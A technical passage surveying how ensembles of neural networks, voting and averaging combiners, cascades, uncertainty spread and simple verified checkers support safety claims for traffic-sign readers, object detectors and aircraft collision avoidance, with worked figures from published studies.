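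Reusing a test set weakens the evidence it provides. If developers add its failures to the training data, the next test on that set partly measures what the networks have memorised. Testing several versions and choosing one that passes also weakens the evidence, even if each version is tested on fresh inputs. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each on a separate set, and all their joint failure rates are exactly at the limit. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

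The developer can label fewer images for a fresh test by keeping the old version of the retrained network. A new identical wrong output can appear only where the retrained network agrees with its partner and the old version did not. The developer can therefore run both versions and the partner on millions of unlabelled images, and ask people to check only those cases. In the TIGARS test, about 2.2% of outputs changed. At that rate, people would have to check at most about 67,000 of 3 million images.

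This check gives an upper limit only on the rate of new joint failures, so the developer has to add it to the limit from the last full test. If each limit is one in a million, the combined limit is two in a million, with at least 90% confidence. Ten such updates would raise the limit to 11 in a million, and each would lower the guaranteed confidence, so the developer needs to run a new full test from time to time.

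Change control keeps these calculations valid. Each test report should name the exact pair of versions it covers, and changing one member at a time makes new joint failures easier to trace. The developer should also keep test images out of the training data and run a new version silently in cars before its output affects driving.

Monitoring provides inputs that no test collection contains. If 10,000 cars each read 100 signs a day, they produce 3 million readings in three days. These readings have no labels, and cars on the same road in the same storm don't provide independent evidence. But people could label a random sample of 30,000 readings, from different places and days, on which the sign readers agreed. If none were wrong, the sample would support the sign readers' claim of one in 10,000 for the conditions in which the cars had driven.

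Zhao and colleagues describe releasing a system with restrictions on its use and relaxing them as evidence from operation accumulates. For example, a pair of sign readers might at first be used only on dry motorways in daylight, and later in rain. After retraining one member, the developer should restore the restrictions until the new pair passes its own joint test.

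## Combining the outputs and acting on disagreement

A joint test records what each network outputs, but the car acts only on the combiner's output. Claim 4 in the safety case is that the combiner is correct and handles disagreement safely. When the same two networks disagree, one combiner may output a wrong speed limit and another may output none.

### Averaging and voting

An averaging combiner outputs the label with the highest total score, while a majority vote counts only each member's chosen label. A developer who uses a vote has to specify what happens when no label has a majority.

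In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) compared these combiners on German road signs. They trained three networks on the same images and tested them on 6,315 others. They also rated how dangerous each confusion would be. For example, they rated reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 as severe, and confusing a pedestrian crossing with a school crossing as harmless.

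| | Accuracy | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 |
| Average | 98.32% | 14 |
| Weighted average | 98.40% | 11 |

The majority vote was less accurate than the best network, as Rosales and colleagues also found for most of their ensembles. This may be partly because Gao and colleagues used the answer from AlexNet, the least accurate network, whenever all three networks differed. Withholding the reading in those cases would have avoided any errors AlexNet made.

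The weighted average gives more influence to networks that made fewer dangerous errors on a separate set of images. EfficientNetB0 received a weight of 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126. The result looks promising, but the difference of six severe errors between the weighted average and the best single network could be due to chance.

The same weights are useless in a vote because EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the total weight and always outvotes the other two. A weighted vote should therefore exactly reproduce EfficientNetB0's results, which are 98.13% accuracy and 17 severe errors. Gao and colleagues instead report 97.13% accuracy and 16 severe errors for the vote, which suggests a mistake somewhere in the published figures.

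Averaging has the opposite weakness to voting, because one very confident network can outweigh two that are right. Suppose two networks give 60 a score of 0.55 and 80 a score of 0.40, while a third gives 60 only 0.02 and 80 a score of 0.98. A majority vote outputs 60, but averaging outputs 80, because the scores add up to 1.12 for 60 and 1.78 for 80. A developer who chooses averaging therefore needs evidence that the scores reflect how often each network is right.

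### What comparing two outputs catches

With only two networks, the combiner can compare their readings and withhold the output when they differ. The table shows every possible outcome, with counts from the earlier example in which each network misreads 100 of 10,000 signs, including 40 that both misread.

| Outcome | Caught? | What the car receives | Signs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks right | Nothing to catch | The correct limit | 9,840 |
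| One wrong | Yes | No reading, with a warning | 120 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | Yes | No reading, with a warning | 10 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | No | A wrong limit | 30 |
| Both miss the sign | No | No reading and no warning | Not included |

The example covers only signs that both networks find, so the developer needs a separate count of signs that both miss. These misses are easy to overlook in a test report because the networks produce no output to compare.

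For ensembles with more members, *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) offers two summary figures. "Average wrong agreement" is the share of all pairwise comparisons in which two members give the same wrong answer, and "average wrong disagreement" is the share in which they give different wrong answers. For the two sign readers, these figures are 0.3% and 0.1%. A developer who selects two networks from a larger group should use the figures for that pair, because the group average could hide a pair that nearly always fails together.

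When an ensemble has only two members, voting can't settle a disagreement between them. Bloomfield and colleagues had this problem with their golf cart, which measured distance with both lidar and a stereo camera. They trusted the lidar more and used the camera as a check. The cart still has a distance measurement when the two disagree, but this approach gives up some of the benefit of diversity, because the cart may act on a wrong lidar reading even when the camera is right.

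### Requiring more agreement

Developers can make a combiner stricter by requiring more members to agree. In the earlier example, one sign in 30 is hard and each network misreads a hard sign with probability 0.3. Suppose an ensemble has five such networks and, as a worst case, all those that misread a sign give the same wrong limit.

| Networks that must agree | Correct readings passed on | Readings withheld | Wrong readings passed on |
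|---|---|---|---|
| One network on its own | 9,900 | 0 | 100 |
| Three of five | 9,946 | 0 | 54 |
| Four of five | 9,843 | 147 | 10 |
| Five of five | 9,723 | 276 | 1 |

Each additional network required to agree reduces availability more and improves safety less than the one before. Requiring four networks instead of three removes 44 wrong readings but loses 103 correct ones, about two for each wrong one removed. Requiring all five removes only nine more wrong readings and loses another 120 correct ones, about 13 for each.

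The table assumes that the networks err independently on any particular hard sign. A labelling error that all five have learned would break this assumption, and no threshold would detect it.

Raising the minimum score, like raising the minimum number of votes, withholds more readings, both right and wrong. The monitor in the aviation case described later also depends on a threshold. Developers should set thresholds using images that are not in the final test. Otherwise they can pick a value that happens to suit the test set, and the measured error rate will be too low.

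deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose borrowing a voting rule from distributed computing. To tolerate f components that may behave in any way at all, a system needs at least 3f + 1 components, and at least 2f + 1 of them must agree. Tolerating one faulty network therefore takes four networks, three of which must agree. The rule is sound if the number of faulty components stays within the limit, but a snow-covered sign can make most of the networks wrong at once. deVadoss and Artzt present no experiments that would show how often this happens.

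Voting can also suppress a correct warning. In their example of a self-driving car, four of five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. The fifth module is mistaken in the example, but the vote would have gone the same way if it had been right. When one kind of error is much more dangerous than the other, a developer may want to require more votes for driving on than for braking.

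Bloomfield and colleagues' golf cart had the opposite problem, since a single brake signal was enough to stop it. The vision system sometimes judged an object at a fixed, safe distance to be too close, so the cart could brake unnecessarily. They propose reacting only after several brake signals in a row. This would remove isolated false alarms but would slightly delay real emergency stops. At 30 frames a second and 50 km/h, waiting for two more frames adds almost a metre to the stopping distance. Waiting would help less with errors that persist from frame to frame.

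### What the car does without a reading

Withholding a reading makes the car safer only if the car can respond safely without one. Gao and colleagues list "failure to produce any output" among the ways a sign reader can fail, because the car may then ignore an important sign.

In every 10,000 cases, the two sign readers produce 70 fewer wrong readings than a single network but 130 more missing ones, some of which the single network would have read correctly. If a missing reading is on average more than 54% (70/130) as harmful as a wrong one, the pair is more dangerous than the single network.

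When the networks disagree, the car could use the lower of the two limits, for example driving at 60 if they read 60 and 80. This may be a reasonable choice in a town but a poor one on a motorway. Gao and colleagues give the highest severity to reading a 120 as a 60 as well as to the reverse, presumably because a car that slows abruptly on a fast road may cause a collision.

*Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, 2024) suggests driving more slowly, or switching on or off the lights that point at the sign. Either could give the networks better images before the car passes the sign. To support claim 4, a developer would have to measure how often these actions lead to a correct reading and how long that takes.

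Withheld readings also tend to come in groups. A pair that withholds 1.3% of readings over a year might withhold a third of its readings during a snowstorm. Keeping to the last known limit for a few hundred metres may work for one unreadable sign but be unsafe for an hour of driving.

### A selector with specialised networks

A selector sends each input to one specialised member instead of running all of them. Bloomfield and colleagues tried this with a Donkey car, a radio-controlled model car with an onboard computer. One network classified the track ahead as a straight or a corner, and a network specialised for that type of track then set the steering angle. In early offline tests, this arrangement did significantly better than a single network, but the classifier sent some images to the wrong specialist.

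The effect of misrouting is easy to calculate. If the selector sends a share r of the images to the wrong specialist, the overall error rate is

(1 − r) × e₁ + r × e₂

where e₁ is a specialist's error rate on its own type of track and e₂ its error rate on the other type. Suppose a general network is wrong on 1% of images, while each specialist is wrong on 0.5% of its own images and 20% of the others. The selector is then worse than the general network once it misroutes more than about 2.6% of images.

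A selector can improve average performance, but it doesn't provide redundancy. Only one specialist processes each image, so the system has no second output to compare, and an error by either the selector or that specialist can be enough to steer the car wrongly. Under the aviation rule described earlier, a part needs the full assurance level if its error alone can cause the effect, so this arrangement doesn't justify lowering the level of any of the three networks.

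A developer could run both specialists on every image and withhold the steering command when they differ. But the specialist for straights performs poorly on corners, so many of the disagreements would be false alarms.

### A cascade that can refuse

A cascade also contains specialised networks, but it can pass an input on or reject it. At the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Aldomà and colleagues built a three-stage cascade for German road signs. Each stage has one network that reads the sign and a second, called the gate, that estimates from the image how likely the first is to be right. If the estimate is above 0.9, the cascade outputs the reading. Otherwise it sends the image to the next stage. If the last gate's estimate is also too low, the cascade outputs no reading and hands over to an external decision-maker, which would typically trigger a safety measure.

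The first reader learned from all 35,209 training images. The second learned only from images the first gate had rejected, and the third only from images both earlier gates had rejected. Each later reader was meant to specialise in images that were difficult for the earlier ones.

Aldomà and colleagues tested the cascade on 12,630 images of 43 kinds of sign. Their published counts also show how the cascade would have performed with only the first stage, or without the last gate.

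| | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader, no gate | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three readers, forced to answer | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |
| First reader and its gate | 52.7% | 5.5% | 41.7% |
| Full cascade | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |

Most of the reduction in errors came from refusing to answer. When the cascade had to give an answer for every image, the two extra readers reduced wrong readings only from 37.5% to 32.7%. Wrong readings fell to 7.9% when the last gate was allowed to refuse.

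The extra stages mainly improved availability, and they made the answers slightly less reliable. The first stage answered 58% of the images, and 9.5% of those answers were wrong. After two stages, the cascade had answered 69%, with 9.9% of the answers wrong. After all three, it had answered 72%, with 11.0% wrong. The third stage gave 430 answers, of which 142 (33%) were wrong. Removing it would lose 288 correct answers and avoid 142 wrong ones, which might be preferable for a safety function.

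The gates' estimates were not accurate enough to use as probabilities. A gate accepts a reading only if its estimate is above 0.9, so if the estimates were accurate, at most about 10% of the readings accepted at each stage would be wrong. The first gate stays within this limit, but the third gate's estimates are far too high for the difficult images that reach it.

The first gate detected 4,038 of the first reader's 4,738 errors, a diagnostic coverage of 85%. It also rejected 1,234 of the reader's 7,892 correct readings, or 16%.

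A gate is also much harder to verify than a comparison of two outputs, which takes a few lines of ordinary code. Each gate is a trained network with more layers than the reader it assesses. The first gate was trained on the same images as the first reader, so a gap in those images could affect both. A developer who used such gates would have to support claim 4 with the same kind of evidence as claim 2, including tests on unseen images and checks on the training data.

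The results provide little evidence of how a cascade would perform in a car, because the readers are so weak. On half of the same test images, the least accurate of Gao and colleagues' networks was right 94% of the time. The best was wrong on fewer than 2% of those images and refused none. The full cascade was wrong about four times as often and refused more than a quarter of the images.

Aldomà and colleagues point out that their method would also work with more accurate readers. It may work less well with them, though, because a reader with 98% accuracy makes few mistakes for its gate to learn from.

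### How a cascade can lose a guarantee

Some networks come with a certifier, a program that can prove the network is locally robust for a particular image, meaning that no change to the image below a certain size would alter the network's output. Combining several such networks in a cascade seems attractive because one may have a guarantee for an image where another has none.

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a cascade that tries the networks in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer can lose the guarantee even when every certifier works correctly. Suppose the certifier cannot certify network A's reading of an image of a sign, but network B has a certified reading of 60. The cascade outputs 60 and treats it as guaranteed. On a slightly darker version of the image, A might have a certified reading of 80, so the cascade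 stops at A and outputs 80. B would still read 60, as its certificate guarantees, but the cascade no longer uses B.

In tests on handwritten digits, Mangal and colleagues found such changes for a large share of the images with supposed guarantees. Most of the digit cascades were less robust than their best single member. The problem was much less common on small photographs.

Mangal and colleagues also proved that weighted voting preserves the guarantee if the certified votes for the winning label outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any other label. Suppose three of five networks have certified readings of 60, one has a certified reading of 80, and one has an uncertified reading of 60. Even if a small change to the image switched the uncertified network to 80, 60 would still win by three votes to two. They found it difficult to improve on single networks this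 way with realistic data, because enough members need guarantees on the same images.

The guarantee covers only stability. Two networks can both have a certified reading of 80 for a sign that shows 60.

The Barcelona cascade doesn't issue certificates, but a small change in an image could also move one of its gates across the threshold and bring in a different reader. A developer should therefore test the whole cascade for robustness, as well as each network.

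### Combining detected objects

An object detector may report several objects in one image, so the combiner first has to match the boxes from different detectors. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Nagao and Machida treat two boxes as a match if they have the same label and an IoU of at least 0.5. A small shift in position can decide whether boxes match. If two boxes, each 40 pixels square, are offset sideways by 10 pixels, their IoU is 1,200/2,000, or 0.6, and they match. If the offset is 15 pixels, the IoU falls to 1,000/2,200, or about 0.45, and the combiner treats one sign as two objects.

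Nagao and Machida compare three rules for what to do after matching:

- The affirmative rule reports every object that at least one detector found.
- The consensus rule reports objects that at least half of the detectors found.
- The unanimous rule reports only objects that all of them found.

Requiring unanimity is cautious for a classifier, because the combiner can refuse to answer when members disagree, but for a detector it deletes any object that one member missed. If only one of two detectors finds a pedestrian, the car receives the same output as for an empty road. The unanimous rule can also delete a pedestrian that both detectors found, if the two boxes don't overlap enough. The affirmative rule keeps these objects but also passes on every false detection. A safer combiner would mark the disputed object as uncertain, so that the car can slow down while it collects more images.

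To judge a group of detectors before choosing a rule, Nagao and Machida introduced two metrics in 2026. Both count missed objects and false detections as errors:

Cov_OD = 1 − average over images of (errors common to all detectors / all objects)

Cer_OD = 1 − average over images of (errors by at least one detector / all objects)

"All objects" includes the detectors' false detections. Suppose an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. The coverage, Cov_OD, is 2/3 because two of the three objects were found by at least one detector. The certainty, Cer_OD, is 1/3 because only the person was found by both. Older metrics that score whole images give zero for both coverage and certainty, since neither detector got everything right.

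Nagao and Machida argue that the reliability of any voting rule lies between these two values. The upper value is optimistic because reaching it requires a combiner that always picks the right detector when the detectors disagree. Real combiners fell short of it in their own tests, which ran up to five detectors in a driving simulator and scored the combined output by mean average precision, the measure used earlier for stop signs.

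| | One detector | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (Cov_OD) | 0.806 | 0.904 | 0.932 | 0.950 | 0.956 |
| Certainty (Cer_OD) | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.628 |
| Precision, affirmative rule | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.588 | 0.563 |
| Precision, consensus rule | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.609 | 0.559 |
| Precision, unanimous rule | 0.522 | 0.521 | 0.481 | 0.493 | 0.410 |

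Each added detector increases coverage but does not always increase the precision of the combined output. RetinaNet, the best single detector, had a precision of 0.588, and only the consensus of four detectors clearly exceeded that.

Adding cameras widened the gap between coverage and precision further. With one detector and five camera positions, coverage rose from 0.806 to 0.903, while precision under the affirmative rule fell from 0.522 to 0.387. The same object appears in a different place in each camera's image, so boxes from the side cameras often don't line up with those from the centre. A real system would have to correct for the cameras' positions before matching the boxes.

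Nagao and Machida recommend the affirmative or consensus rule when coverage is high, and the unanimous rule when certainty is high. Their data don't support the second recommendation. Although groups with higher certainty tended to score better under the unanimous rule, that rule had the lowest precision in all 35 groups of three detectors they tested, including those with the highest certainty.

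They also recommend choosing a third detector that has low certainty when paired with each of the first two. Low certainty can indicate useful differences between detectors, but a detector can also lower it just by making more mistakes. Pairing FCOS with SSD, the weakest of the five detectors, gave the highest coverage of any pair (0.929), but their combined output was less precise than FCOS alone, even under the affirmative rule.

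The metrics count an object that every detector missed in the same way as a false object that every detector reported. A developer making a safety claim should report the two separately, because missing a pedestrian is usually much more dangerous than braking for one who isn't there.

### Spread among members as a warning

The size of the disagreement between members may indicate how far to trust the combined output. If five networks estimate the distance to a vehicle as 48 to 52 metres, the average is probably more trustworthy than if the estimates range from 30 to 70.

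This is a common use of deep ensembles, groups of networks that usually share a design and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, rates them among the best methods for recognising unfamiliar images, although training and running M networks takes M times as much computation as training and running one.

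For labels, the combiner has to keep the individual scores as well as their average. If two networks each give the labels 60 and 80 a score of 0.5, the average is 0.5 for both labels, but it is also 0.5 if one network is certain of 60 and the other is certain of 80. In the first case, the sign may be half covered, and more training probably won't help. In the second, the networks have learned different things, which suggests that the training data contained too few signs of this kind. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic, and a spread between members mainly reveals the epistemic kind.

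Ensembles that use less compute may not produce a useful spread of predictions. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested a method in which the members share most of their weights. On a handwritten-digit task, the four members almost never disagreed, even when given distorted images or images of a completely different kind. Separately trained networks disagreed substantially. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) warns that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model can also disagree too little.

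The spread is also not an error margin. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which applies ensembles to engineering simulations, cautions against reading the spread as a calibrated interval and notes that the estimate is less stable when the ensemble is small. If three networks' distance estimates differ by two metres, the true distance could still be ten metres from their average. A developer has to measure how large the errors are at each level of spread.

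### A safety argument based on spread

Eilers, Burton and colleagues put this kind of warning into a safety argument in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (2023). Their system is a simulated agent that has to avoid obstacles as it moves around a ten-by-ten grid. They trained an ensemble of agents with known obstacles, then added an obstacle of a kind not used in training.

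The warning depends on the variance in how many members choose each move. Suppose eight members can each go up, down, left or right. If all eight go up, the counts are 8, 0, 0 and 0, with a variance of 12. If two choose each direction, the variance is zero. A low variance therefore means high uncertainty, and the system switches to a backup behaviour when the variance falls below a threshold.

Members may also disagree because two moves are equally good. For example, on a diagonal path to the goal, going up and going right are both sensible. To avoid these false alarms, Eilers and colleagues replaced the unknown obstacle with a known one, measured the disagreement again, and subtracted this second value from the first.

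| | Missed hazards per 1,000 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 41.6 | None |
| Warning from disagreement | 3.9 | 11.5% |
| Warning with correction | 2.5 | 11.2% |

Eilers and colleagues draw their argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The top claim is that the remaining risk of hitting an obstacle is sufficiently low, and below it are measures taken during development and measures that work during operation, such as the warning. If the target is fewer than three missed hazards per 1,000, the agent fails with no warning or the simple one, but passes with the corrected one. They suggest repeating this process, possibly to reduce false alarms next. This approach is a sensible way to connect a combiner to a measurable claim, and it shows exactly which improvement the argument depends on.

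The evidence is much weaker than the structure of the argument. The correction requires the system to identify which obstacle is unfamiliar so that it can substitute a familiar one, but a real car would need the warning because it lacks this information. The test also assumes that the agent always avoids the obstacle after a warning, which is the part of claim 4 that a car developer would have to prove. Eilers and colleagues leave finding a suitable familiar situation automatically to future work, and say that certification would require further investigation on more realistic applications.

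Spread does not reveal errors that the members make confidently together. Two sign readers that have learned the same labelling error may both give the wrong speed limit a score of 0.98, and the spread will be almost zero. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* likewise notes that highly correlated members produce a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. Gottschalk and colleagues' tests suggest that this concern is realistic, since when one of their two most confident networks made an error, the other nearly always did too.

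A developer can measure this weakness by counting the errors that remain below the warning threshold. Suppose an ensemble makes 100 dangerous errors in 10,000 images, and the spread exceeds the threshold for 90 of them. The safety claim then depends on the other ten, however well the warning works on average. The developer can also examine those ten for a shared cause, such as a labelling rule or a type of sign that was missing from the training images.

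## Pairing a network with a simpler, conventionally verified channel

When every member of an ensemble has learned the same mistake, no way of combining their outputs will reveal it. A developer can instead let one network do the task and add a much simpler checker that looks for dangerous outputs and overrides them. The checker is ordinary code or electronics, so engineers can verify it with methods that don't work for trained weights.

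### How a checker works

The golf cart that Bloomfield and colleagues tested had a checker of this kind. A neural network recognised vehicles and people in camera images, while a lidar-based safety monitor looked for objects in the camera's blind spot and overrode the controls if one came too close. The monitor only compared a measured distance with a limit, so it didn't have to recognise the object.

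Other checkers use physical limits or stored data. For the sign reader, a few lines of code could reject a reading of 85 in a country with no such speed limit, or a reading above the limit stored in a map. Two functions can also check each other. If the cart's object recognition finds a vehicle, the distance measurement should return a plausible value, and if the recognition finds nothing, the distance measurement should return no value.

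In run-time assurance, a monitor watches the whole system and switches to a simpler backup controller when the system approaches a safety limit. ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for building aircraft systems this way. For example, a network might steer a drone along an efficient route, and the monitor would switch to a plain autopilot whenever the drone came within 50 metres of the edge of its permitted airspace. The developer has to verify the monitor, the switch and the autopilot thoroughly. The network mainly has to perform well enough that the autopilot rarely has to take over.

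The main safety claim is therefore about the checker instead of the network. In the claim tree for the two sign readers, the hardest claim to support was that the networks rarely fail together. With a checker, the developer instead claims that the checker catches every dangerous output, and supports this with code review, proof and conventional tests. This evidence remains valid after the network is retrained, because new weights don't change the checker's code.

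Simple logic still depends on a working sensor. In laboratory tests of the golf cart, the lidar sometimes missed an obstacle in the camera's blind spot or measured its distance inaccurately, and the testers had to move the obstacle before the cart would brake. The lidar log showed that the cart should have stopped much earlier. The blind-spot problem had not appeared in fully virtual tests.

### A bound that does not need independent failures

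*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that a sufficiently simple second channel also makes the mathematics easier. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it was allowed to fail on up to one in 1,000 demands (situations that require a shutdown). The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

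Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never violate the critical safety properties, however long it operates. Nobody can be certain of this, so an assessor gives a probability that the channel is imperfect. If channel A fails on a random demand with probability p_A, and channel B is imperfect with probability p_B, then

P(both fail on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The argument has three steps:

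1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect channel never fails, so B must be imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails on every demand that defeats A. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed property of its design and doesn't vary between demands. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A on one demand gives no further information about it, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

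The second step avoids the independence problem. With two networks, a developer has to estimate how much their difficult inputs overlap. This bound assumes the greatest possible overlap, so the developer doesn't have to estimate it.

The bound requires that either channel can bring the system to a safe state alone, and that the two share very little. A car's network operates continuously rather than on demand, and its checker can only raise an alarm. For such systems, Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound. The rate of uncaught dangerous failures is at most the network's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the checker is imperfect, plus a term for failures of anything the two share.

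### An example with numbers

Suppose a network fails on one demand in 1,000, and an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the checker is imperfect. The probability that both channels fail on a demand is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. If the second channel were instead another network that fails on 1% of demands, multiplying the two rates would be valid only if the networks failed independently. Without independence, the two rates show only that both networks fail together on at most one demand in 1,000.

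The two 1% figures mean different things. A network with a 1% error rate will certainly fail sometimes, whereas the checker has a 99% chance of never failing and a 1% chance of being, at worst, useless. If a fleet of cars uses the same checker, there is a 1% chance that every car fails on one demand in 1,000. A regulator may reasonably worry more about that outcome than about the average.

The calculation so far treats the two probabilities as known, but an assessor can only estimate them, and the estimates may be linked. If the network fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also cast doubt on the checker. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that a common fault defeats both channels:

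C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest a C of one in 100,000, taken from the limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about common-cause faults. The example system would then fail about twice in 100,000 demands. Better channels can't reduce that rate much further. If p_A and p_B were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. For a sign reader and a checker that use the same camera, C would probably be much larger.

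The bound can also greatly reduce testing. Showing that the network fails at most once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 failure-free tests, compared with 300,000 to show one failure in 100,000 for the whole system. Verifying the checker provides the remaining factor of 100. Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule for combining levels of confidence by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. Under this rule, an assessor who is 95% confident in the network's figure and 90% confident in the checker's can be 85% confident in the product.

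The probability of imperfection is the weakest number. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for thoroughly verified software, but they concede that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. A single failure in the final tests would also refute the claim, and the developer would have to replace the whole channel. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later modelled a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

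### Why a perception network can't claim perfection

A trained network that interprets camera images cannot plausibly serve as the possibly perfect channel. Proving perfection requires a complete specification, and nobody can write one that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Tests of perception networks also keep finding errors, and a single error refutes a claim of perfection. Some images are too ambiguous for any network to interpret reliably.

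A long record without failures wouldn't change this. Such a record makes it more plausible that simple, well-verified software has no faults, but for a perception network it more likely means that the tests contained too few difficult images.

The comparison code in an ensemble might well be perfect, since it is only a few lines long, but this guarantees only that it detects when two readings differ. The second channel consists of that code and the second network, so it is as imperfect as that network.

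A check that reruns the same network has a similar problem. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) creates many slightly altered copies of an image and accepts the network's label only if enough of the copies receive the same one. Otherwise, a human expert examines the image. The method is meant to detect images that someone has manipulated to fool the network, which often differ only slightly from images with a different label. It is much less suited to errors that the network makes consistently. If faded 30s were labeled as 80s in the training data, the network would probably label most altered copies of a faded 30 as 80 too.

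### Choosing what to check

A perfect checker is of little use if it checks the wrong property. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers could not send commands to the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system used its output only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest checking how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

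In 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 added to the danger even though it worked exactly as specified. It treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that developers should take the properties to check from the system's safety case, because the mistake is often in the requirements for individual components. They also point out that a measured property may match the real danger well in some situations and badly in others. Its accuracy therefore concerns reliability, and a developer can't include it in a claim of perfection.

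This makes the bound much less useful for a lidar checker, because the lidar's measurements are imperfect even if the code that compares a distance with a limit is perfect. If heavy rain affects both the lidar and the camera, the developer must again measure how often two imperfect channels fail together.

### Lookup tables that correct a network

For a few tasks, engineers have a complete table of right answers, which a checker can use to correct every error a neural network makes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* studies this approach for ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb, descend or turn. ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that needs at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight computer has about 512 MB. A neural network can learn most of the table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

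A safety net stores the right answer for each input that the network gets wrong. To build it, developers run the network on every input in the original lookup table and save the corrections in a smaller table. In operation, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Even a poor network is safe with this arrangement, but it needs more corrections.

The study built safety nets for two simplified, open-source versions of the system, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison, based on a plain list that stores one byte of advice for every input.

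| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs covered | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Inputs the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Plain list of advice | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Both safety nets respond in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and the system needs new advice only once a second. They are also far smaller than 4 GiB, but that figure is for a much more detailed system. For the simplified versions, the plain list would be smaller than the safety net and would need no neural network. The study estimates that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the list. Networks may well save more space at full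 scale, where the number of inputs for one part of the horizontal system rises from about 54,000 to 1.2 billion, but the study did not test this.

The guarantee of correct answers applies only to the inputs in the table. The horizontal version assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Both versions round a real situation to the nearest stored one, whereas the original system interpolates between entries. An earlier safety net from 2021 used formal verification to cover whole regions between the stored points, though only for a reduced version of the task.

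The study maps its method to EASA's proposed objectives and argues that the exhaustive check meets several of them, whichever network the developer chooses. This is a proposed certification argument, not a decision by EASA. The argument is convincing for the stored inputs, but it depends on the original table being correct.

A sign reader can't use this method because nobody can list every possible image with its right answer. Even at 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are about 10^2466 possible images.

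### A run-time monitor and ISO 26262

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, apply a checker to perception. Engineers write a safety rule in a formal language for signals that change over time, and a program turns the rule into monitoring code. Yang and Wang tested a rule that requires any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to be detected with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. If the network breaks the rule, the monitor can trigger a stop, reduce speed or switch to a backup.

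In a driving simulator, a pedestrian detector broke the rule in 31 of 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor caught 29 of these failures and used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time. In one of these, the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames when the car turned into low sun, and the monitor flagged the disappearance.

The monitor detected 29 of 31 failures, which is encouraging, but with so few failures, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang also defined a failure as a violation of the monitor's rule, so the result mainly shows that the monitor applies the rule correctly. The rule depends on the network's output, so if the network never detects a pedestrian, the monitor has nothing to follow.

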